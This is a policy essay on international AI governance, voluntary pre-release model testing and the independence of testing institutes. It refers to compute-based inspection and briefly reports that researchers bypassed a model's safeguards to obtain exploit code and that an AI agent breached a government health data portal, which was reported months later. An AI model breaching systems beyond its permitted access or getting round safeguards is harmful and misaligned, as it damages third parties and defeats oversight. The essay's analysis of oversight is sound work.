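China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and will promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

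China's government set out its position in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published in October 2023. It wants all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and supports talks within the UN on creating an international institution. It opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and objects to using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt supply chains. It also says that AI should always stay under human control and calls for testing based on levels of risk. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

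This position fits China's interests because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and a rule against unilateral measures would remove one of the main obstacles to Chinese developers. But other countries can sincerely share the view even if China has a selfish reason for it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI.

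It isn't clear what WAICO will do. The experts summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and they saw more symbolism than commitment in WAICO. The experts also thought that China had so far helped other countries more by publishing its models than through diplomacy.

The four existing bodies have very little power between them:

| Body | Members | Funding | What it may do |
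|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Members pay for their own institutes | Joint tests and guidance |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Support from the UN Secretariat | Annual assessment, without recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Support from the UN Secretariat | Discussion |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | Not announced | Promote cooperation; no announced power over companies |

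### Altman's forum

None of these bodies can withhold anything from a country that ignores it, but the one Sam Altman has proposed could. In an essay for the *Financial Times*, Altman (2026) called for a US-led international forum to agree on safety standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts.

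A country would join the forum by following its rules. Companies in member countries would undergo regular audits and certification in return for dependable access to advanced AI systems. Axios describes this as using access to models and markets as leverage. Altman also wants the forum to restrain developers by protecting them from commercial pressure to race. If the world fails to agree on standards, he expects the only remaining option to be severe restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country separately.

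He suggested starting with the G7, a group of rich democracies. Altman and other AI executives had discussed the idea with its leaders at a lunch in France in June. Afterwards Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, spoke of a space for "the different democratic countries" to work together, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). In September OpenAI published proposals for international standards, including new ways to track misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The proposals followed talks between the United States and China, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026).

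Altman's short essay leaves out a good deal. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the results are enforceable. It's also unclear how the leverage would work on developers. Losing access to American models would hurt a bank in Brazil or a software company in Poland, but not OpenAI, which already has the models. To restrain a frontier developer, the other members would have to be willing to keep its products out of their markets, and Altman doesn't say who would decide this or how.

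OpenAI sells frontier systems, so it would also benefit if membership came with access to them. This is a good reason for somebody else to design the certificates, though it doesn't make the idea a bad one.

### A club or a universal body?

The G7 hasn't made much use of the speed its small size should allow. Its seven leaders can agree on a text over a weekend, while UN members took 22 months to hold the first session of the global dialogue on AI they promised in September 2024. The G7 already has a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on how they manage risks. Ministers updated it in May 2026, but the leaders didn't mention it in the declarations they adopted in June.

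A club led by the United States also depends on its government wanting to lead. At the UN in September, Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump said the country "rejects" global governance. The administration has been more interested in trade. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June.

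The club would include the United States, which has most of the computing power and whose companies make most of the leading models, but it would leave out China, the only other country with a large share. Access to American models is weak leverage over a country that makes its own, and it becomes weaker elsewhere as Chinese developers publish theirs. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were expensive or hard to get. The US government weakened this leverage further in June when it held back Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and many Pax Silica signatories now want reassurance that their access will last. Access works poorly as a reward if countries think the United States may withdraw it for unrelated reasons.

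A universal body could include China and would have a better claim to speak for the people whom AI might harm. However, its rules would probably be weak, because countries that disagree on many issues would have to approve them. The choice between a universal body and a narrower one may be less stark than it is often made out to be. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, presumably hoping to gain from both.

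The best compromise may be a club that any country can join by meeting published technical standards. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is close to this. China could still refuse to join, but it would be harder to call the club exclusive. Lehane's phrase about democratic countries implies a political condition instead, which a government can't meet by improving its tests.

### What nuclear inspectors count

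Altman cites the IAEA, founded in 1957, to show that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology even during a cold war. The comparison is worth testing in detail because inspection would do more than any other task to stop countries from racing.

Nuclear inspectors mainly count material. The IAEA uses a measure called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which somebody could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Each state declares what it has and where. Inspectors check the records, weigh and measure samples, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. If the figures don't match, the state has to explain why.

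Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can work well. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and worked out that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But inspectors can miss what a state doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War they found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. The IAEA also can't punish states. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

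States accepted inspection because they got help with nuclear power in return and because suppliers of reactors and fuel increasingly insisted on it. Most countries also preferred that their neighbours not have the bomb. Some, including West Germany, worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets or put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. To reassure them, the United States offered in 1967 to open its own civilian plants to inspection.

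The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never required the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as everyone else. Nuclear inspection mostly stops countries without the weapon from getting it. The biggest difference with AI is that inspection would have to begin with the two countries that are furthest ahead.

Arms control between the superpowers is a closer match. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what came out of the gate and could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, so they didn't need to see everything inside. Each side accepted this because the other did too, and because the inspectors learned little beyond what the treaty required.

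### What would have to be visible in AI?

Advanced chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. That many chips need roughly 45 megawatts of electricity and are hard to hide in an ordinary building. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track them from the factory.

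Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might tell the difference. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on that its owner couldn't alter. The developer would keep a record of its training and later show that the saved weights matched it. Inspectors would also need to know where the large stocks of chips were, so that nobody could train a model on hidden ones. Together, these measures would let inspectors confirm how much computing a developer had used without making it publish the model.

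The plan needs secure hardware and software that both sides trust, but each government would suspect the other of tampering. It would also become less reliable over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas uranium doesn't get easier to turn into a bomb each year. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the computing threshold, and would then have many more sites to watch.

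Even perfect monitoring of chips would only show that somebody had trained a large model. An evaluator has to test the model to learn whether it can break into networks. A government that regards the model as a military asset won't want foreign testers to learn this. It might let foreign observers check that its own institute follows an agreed procedure when running the test. This would require a common method for testing agents, which the institutes' network has not yet written.

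The nuclear precedent therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Altman's. Rivals can accept inspection when there is something specific to count and both sides submit to it. Inspectors can count AI chips, so an early agreement could begin with large data centres. Nobody has yet found an equally objective way to measure what a finished model can do.

### One organisation or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp draw on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to consider whether the world needs a single AI organisation. Most of their arguments have held up well.

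Two advantages of centralising are that a single body has more political weight than a dozen small ones and costs less to take part in. A poor country can send a delegation to one organisation but not to every summit, so fragmentation tends to favour rich countries. Within about six weeks in summer 2026, for example, diplomats who wanted to follow AI could have gone to the G7 in France, Pax Silica in Washington, at least three UN events in Geneva and the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

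One argument against a central international body is that big institutions are slow to set up and hard to change. Cihon and colleagues compare rounds of trade talks. In 1947, a small group of countries agreed on tariff cuts in about eight months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved more than 120 parties, took over seven years. A central body also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and loose rules that nearly all do. If it chooses wrongly at the start, everyone may be stuck with that choice.

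Having several bodies lets governments take a question to whichever one suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. This can be harmful, as when rich countries in the 1980s moved negotiations on patents and copyright from a UN agency to trade talks, where they had more bargaining power. But it can also help governments get a decision from one body when another is deadlocked.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than fragmentation, but that a badly designed one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and wanted researchers to monitor whether the separate bodies began to work together. Six years later the evidence is mixed. The institutes' network and the UN panel complement each other reasonably well, since the network works on testing methods and the panel summarises results for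 governments. WAICO and the American initiatives look more like rivals, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe feared that the two would divide governance into blocs.

The tasks also differ in how much they need a single body. Two scientific panels could check each other's conclusions, and two research projects could try different ideas. Two sets of inspectors with different thresholds would be much less useful, because a developer could choose the country with weaker inspections. If governments want to centralise anything, inspection of the largest data centres is probably the best candidate, and it is coherent enough to satisfy Cihon and colleagues' condition.

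### The test case

If the developer is in a country outside the arrangement, it has no duty to submit its model to anyone abroad, even though the model can still break into well-defended networks. If that country's testers find the problem on day 12, they may tell only their own government, which might see the finding as an opportunity. The rest of the world could easily learn of the danger on day 30 or later.

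The institutes' network couldn't demand a copy of the model. A member might hear about the finding informally from a contact in the developer's country. The UN panel could describe the incident in its next annual report. If the developer's country belonged to WAICO, it would be a natural place to raise the matter, but nothing WAICO's founders have announced would let it delay a release.

Under Altman's forum or Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, members could threaten to shut the developer out of their markets. That might work on a company that earns most of its money abroad, but it would have little effect on one with a large home market. Refusing to sell chips to the country would slow the developer's next model, but this one has already finished training. Membership sanctions are designed to change how a government regulates over several years, so they are poorly suited to getting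 a decision within 18 days.

An inspection agreement would help earlier. If inspectors were already watching large data centres, other governments would have known about the model months in advance and could have asked how its developer planned to test it. But the country would have to have accepted inspection, and then it wouldn't really be outside the arrangement.

That leaves direct diplomacy. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around Xi's visit to the White House, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Neither government wants criminals to have a tool that can break into its banks, so a warning between them on day 12 is plausible even without a treaty. A warning would be more likely if they had agreed beforehand who should call whom and what counts as an emergency. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account suggested that the two countries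 cooperate on a similar problem, responding to incidents involving models with published weights.

On day 30 the developer releases the model. If it is available only through a website, other countries can block the site, though determined attackers will get around the block. If the developer publishes the weights, no country can take them back. The members' institutes can then test the model within days and share what they find, while their cybersecurity agencies help likely victims fix the weaknesses it exploits.

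## Does testing work without legal power?

A government needs early access to a dangerous model to test it before release. Most governments that get early access have no legal right to it, and people disagree about how much that matters. Those who favour voluntary testing predict that developers will hand over their models in time for a proper test, and will fix or hold back a model that does badly, even though no law requires them to. Opponents predict that developers will cooperate only while they give up little by doing so.

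Both sides of the argument expect a developer to cooperate when a finding is minor, because it has little to lose, so routine tests can't show which side is right. The informative cases are those in which a finding threatens a launch. The United States had two in June 2026.

### Seeing, asking and stopping

"Legal power" can mean three different things here.

The power to see a model lets testers run it, ideally with its safeguards off. In the test case, this is how they make the finding on day 12. The power to demand information covers things that testers can't learn by running the model, such as the developer's own test results or an accident inside the company. In the test case, officials would need it to check the developer's claim that its staff watch for suspicious accounts. The power to delay or stop a release determines what happens on day 30.

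A body can hold one of these powers without the others. American crash investigators can demand an airline's records but can't ground its aircraft. The EU's AI Office has all three powers, at least after a model is on the European market. In summer 2026 the American government stopped one release and delayed another, though it had no general right to see frontier models or ask about them.

People who oppose licensing object to the power to stop a release. Their arguments have much less force against a duty to report accidents, which doesn't keep anything off the market.

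### The June order

President Trump's executive order 14409, of 2 June, sets up voluntary testing for one danger, hacking. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

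A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites critical infrastructure companies as an example. Early access is meant to let an electricity company, for instance, use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

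The scheme asks developers to allow up to 30 days for review, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The original draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

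The order only declines to authorise mandatory licensing, although officials have described it as a ban. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence from Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported an official as saying that the White House had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. In October, Conner still described the process as unpublished. This secrecy makes the scheme very hard for outsiders to judge, since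 they can't tell whether any developer has refused to take part.

### One official sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The objection slightly overstates the director's freedom, because three agencies develop the tests and the director has to consult several other officials. But they all work for the same administration, and the tests are classified. If a faulty test put a dangerous model just below the threshold, officials would not ask for early access to it under the scheme, and the public might never learn why.

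The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

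Outside assessors would add a step to a review that already has to fit into 30 days, and they wouldn't oblige any developer to take part. They might persuade some, though, because trust matters more when developers can refuse a test. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners looks like an easy improvement, since early access to a frontier model is commercially valuable and companies that don't get it will want to know why.

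### How the government withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a few organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

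The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's reply that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic later said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

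The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time anyone had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

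It is doubtful that the law allows this. A model's weights are technology that can be exported, but Fable's customers receive only answers to their questions, never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. The department could argue that a rival might train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. Even so, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

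Also, export controls took Fable off the market only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign customers from its American ones. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have obeyed the letter and kept selling to Americans, some of whom might also be criminals.

The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if it didn't.

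### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI agreed, although Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it was starting with a limited preview. Executives told WIRED that they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but couldn't share details of how the White House was approving customers (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*).

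CAISI then did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". However, a source had told Axios in June that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

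| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Method | Letter requiring an export licence | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export control law, disputed | None |
| Effect | Off the market for 19 days | Limited to approved partners for about two weeks |
| How it ended | New filter and promises to Commerce | More tests and meetings |

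### What the September pact adds

Six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the accord's four steps involves giving the government a model to test, telling it about an accident or delaying a release on its advice.

At the signing of the accord, Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies' outside auditors could be useful to the government, but only if the companies let them share their findings with it.

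### How voluntary was the cooperation?

The release of GPT-5.6 is the best example of a developer changing its plans at a government's request. OpenAI gave officials access to the model, delayed the release by about two weeks and let officials influence which customers it chose. If developers usually cooperated like this, a law might add little.

But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its main rival's best models off the market. A source told Axios that the company had already been working with the administration by then, so fear can't explain all of its cooperation, though it may explain why OpenAI accepted the delay. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal"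 if they didn't follow the route in the June order, S&P Global (2026) reported. A scheme backed by that threat isn't purely voluntary, so its results don't show how developers would treat a testing institute in a country that couldn't make such a threat.

Earlier cooperation is cleaner evidence because Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements with the American institute in 2024, when nobody had used export controls against a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company let the US government, AISI and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards before launch, and they and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on this. This cooperation and AISI's record of finding weaknesses before release show that developers do give access without a legal duty.

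This evidence comes from the companies that chose to take part, and it doesn't show that a developer would accept a long delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early American agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The Fable episode is harder to interpret. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused to act on a serious finding until the government forced it to, as critics of voluntary testing predict. If Anthropic is right, officials withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a trivial finding. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would support Anthropic's account, but CAISI has not published its results and Anthropic has an interest in the matter.

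The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. With a scale like this, a developer and a government could decide before a launch which scores would justify a delay, which would make a refusal much easier to recognise.

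Government testers already had access to the model, so a stronger right to see it would probably have made no difference. There was no fair procedure for deciding whether a late finding justified a withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to.

### Where voluntary cooperation fell short

Voluntary access has sometimes lasted less than a week. In September, a White House request temporarily stopped AISI's access to new models.

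Late reporting is a different problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

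A right to test models before release would not have helped Australia, which needed to know about a breach that had already happened. OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6 for American officials in the same month as the breach, but its good relations with that government did not help Australia either.

This is the clearest case for a legal duty, because telling a government that you have broken into one of its systems is far less of a burden than delaying a product, yet it still took about three months. But legislators would have to write the duty with such cases in mind. The deadlines in California and New York apply to reports to state offices, which have no obvious reason to alert the Australian government. A breach with minor effects might also fall outside the legal definition of a critical incident. And a deadline that runs from the day a company discovers an incident won't help if the company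 is slow to notice it. A law could address that by also requiring developers to keep and review records of what their agents do.

### How to settle the question

Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to enforce its duties on frontier developers, while the United States has kept its own review voluntary. Developers sell many of the same models in both places, so researchers could compare what each government got. For each model they would need to record:

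- when officials first received the model, or documents about it, relative to the launch;
- what they received, including any version without safeguards and the developer's own test results;
- what the developer changed after a bad finding, and how long it delayed the release;
- how soon officials heard about any incident.

The voluntary system could well do better on early access. American officials saw GPT-5.6 before its launch, whereas under the European code of practice companies report on a model's risks at about the time they release it. European law is more likely to help with obtaining documents and incident reports, which the AI Office can demand. If the American government got the same material just as quickly, and developers acted on its findings just as often, the case for legal duties would be much weaker.

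Average rates of cooperation could be misleading, however. Testing probably won't turn up anything that threatens the launch of most models, so a developer could cooperate nineteen times out of twenty and refuse in the one case that mattered. Researchers should look separately at the most serious findings, though there may be only a few each year.

The EU and US systems also affect each other. A developer that has to prepare a file for EU regulators can send a copy to the US government with little extra work, which would make voluntary disclosure seem to work better than it would on its own. The threat of export controls has a similar effect. Britain would therefore be a useful third case, because AISI tests many of the same models but has no power to demand information or stop a release.

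Much of the record needed to answer this question is secret, but the American government could publish the dates when it received each model and when it gave the developer its findings, without revealing how any model hacks. The AI Office could do the same.

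## Independence from companies and from the government

Such a record would be worth little if a developer or a politician could have an awkward entry removed. An oversight body needs independence to prevent this. Independence has four parts, and a body can have some without the others:

- **Money:** who pays for the body, and whether they can stop paying.
- **Appointments:** who chooses its leaders and staff, and who can dismiss them.
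- **Information:** whether it can demand models and documents or has to ask for them.
- **Publication:** whether it can release a finding without anyone's permission.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, gets its budget from Congress, not from the companies it tests. But the administration chooses its director, and developers decide whether to give it access to their models. The president cannot dismiss the staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, but METR needed free computing power from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents.

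| Body | Money | Appointments | Information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Congress | Administration | Voluntary agreements | No recent public reports |
| AISI (UK) | Government | Government | Voluntary agreements | Some results |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Board with an independent majority | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | Not settled |
| Evaluator under California's SB 813 | Developer may pay | Its own management | Whatever the developer provides | No duty to report findings on a model |

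### Why one protection can weaken another

Protecting an oversight body from companies often makes it more dependent on politicians. If Congress bans industry funding, the body has to depend on an annual budget, which legislators can cut if they dislike a finding. If developers fund the body, they gain that power over it instead. Similarly, a rule against hiring from AI companies keeps out people with divided loyalties, but it also lets officials reject almost any expert, and they might enforce it only against people from companies they dislike.

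A compulsory levy avoids part of this, because companies can't refuse to pay and Congress needn't vote on the money every year. But it may not help if the president can appoint a leader who doesn't want the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court approved in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

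Openness protects against influence from both companies and the government. In September 2019, for example, Trump warned that Hurricane Dorian would most likely hit Alabama, and the local office of the National Weather Service publicly told residents that it wouldn't. Five days later its parent agency, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, issued an unsigned statement criticising the local office. An outside panel found that the agency's acting head had broken its policy on scientific integrity. Residents still got the correct forecast, because the forecasters had published it before anyone could interfere. Testers who evaluate an AI model in secret don't have the protection of such a public record.

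### CAISSI's missing director and missing reports

In April 2026 Burns became director of the American institute, then called CAISI, but lost the post within days. An Associated Press investigation, which ABC News published on 8 November, found that the administration had fired him. The reason is less certain. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, unnamed sources told The Washington Post that the administration pushed Burns out because he had once worked at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute.

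His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called it a delicate moment for federal technology policy. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason for his departure. The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

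In August, Congress questioned why the institute had stopped publishing reports. The reasons could be ordinary. The institute had lost other staff, its acting director had another full-time job and might hesitate to approve a contentious report, and some of the work is classified. Political pressure would also explain it, but the AP found no specific report that an official had altered or suppressed. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests was not publicly trying to weaken it.

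Most of what outsiders know about the White House's role comes from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men six months earlier, around the time Burns left, to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the department.

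In November, two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. The two accounts are consistent, but they don't show whether anyone at the White House can change a test result.

Critics fear that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. If so, companies could influence the institute through the White House, which they can't do through its budget. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because findings do little good if they never reach anyone with power, and the institute was easy to overlook where it was. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse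 for software vulnerabilities, in July, it named the Commerce Department and several other agencies as participants, but not CAISI.

Testers can brief the White House without taking instructions from it. Their independence depends on whether officials there see a finding only once it is final or can edit it first. In the test case, an administration that wanted the model released could have the day-12 finding softened, and one that was feuding with the developer could have it exaggerated. Either would be harder if the testers sent the same written finding to congressional committees on the same day.

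### What the Supreme Court decided

CAISI has never had much legal protection, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. Congress used to be able to give a body more protection by setting it up as a commission whose members the president could not remove without a good reason. The FTC, for example, had five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without accusing them of any of these.

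In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices ruled on 29 June that President Trump was entitled to fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses it on the president's behalf must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent from 1935. The Court had been weakening that precedent for years, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the Court had already let Trump fire the head of the consumer finance bureau in his first term.

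If an AI regulator had the power to write rules or fine developers, a president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders. Sunstein suggests that a president might publicly promise to remove members of an AI commission only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it might be politically embarrassing.

Roberts also argued that independence makes government less accountable. Voters know whom to blame when a president makes a bad decision, but a commission outside the president's control often answers to Congress instead. This argument is a good one for decisions such as taking a widely used AI model off the market, which requires weighing safety against the economy and national defence. It is much weaker for test results, because how often a model breaks into a network isn't a question of policy.

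The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately because of its distinct history. On the same day, it let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this as upholding the Federal Reserve's protection, but *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling. Five justices thought Cook should have had a chance to respond before her dismissal. Either way, a new AI commission would have no history comparable to the Federal Reserve's to rely on.

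The FTC decision might also affect ordinary staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority used unusually broad language and mentioned no exception for civil servants, although other precedents still protect them. For a testing institute, the job security of staff could matter more than that of the director. A tester who fears dismissal might leave an awkward result out of the draft, so that even an honest director would not see it.

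### What Congress can still do

Congress can give a regulator less power from the start. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that lawmakers had been more willing to give agencies broad powers when presidents couldn't easily control them, as Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* explains. Legislators who write an AI law now know they are giving its powers to the president. This strengthens the case for a short list of risks and clear grounds for blocking a model, both of which Anthropic has proposed.

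The Congressional Research Service lists several other options, including Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders, a minimum number of commissioners who must be present for a vote (a quorum), and a majority large enough that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. But such rules can also stop a commission from acting. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could no longer vote on enforcement cases. If an AI commission with the power to block models lacked a quorum on day 30, the developer could release its model.

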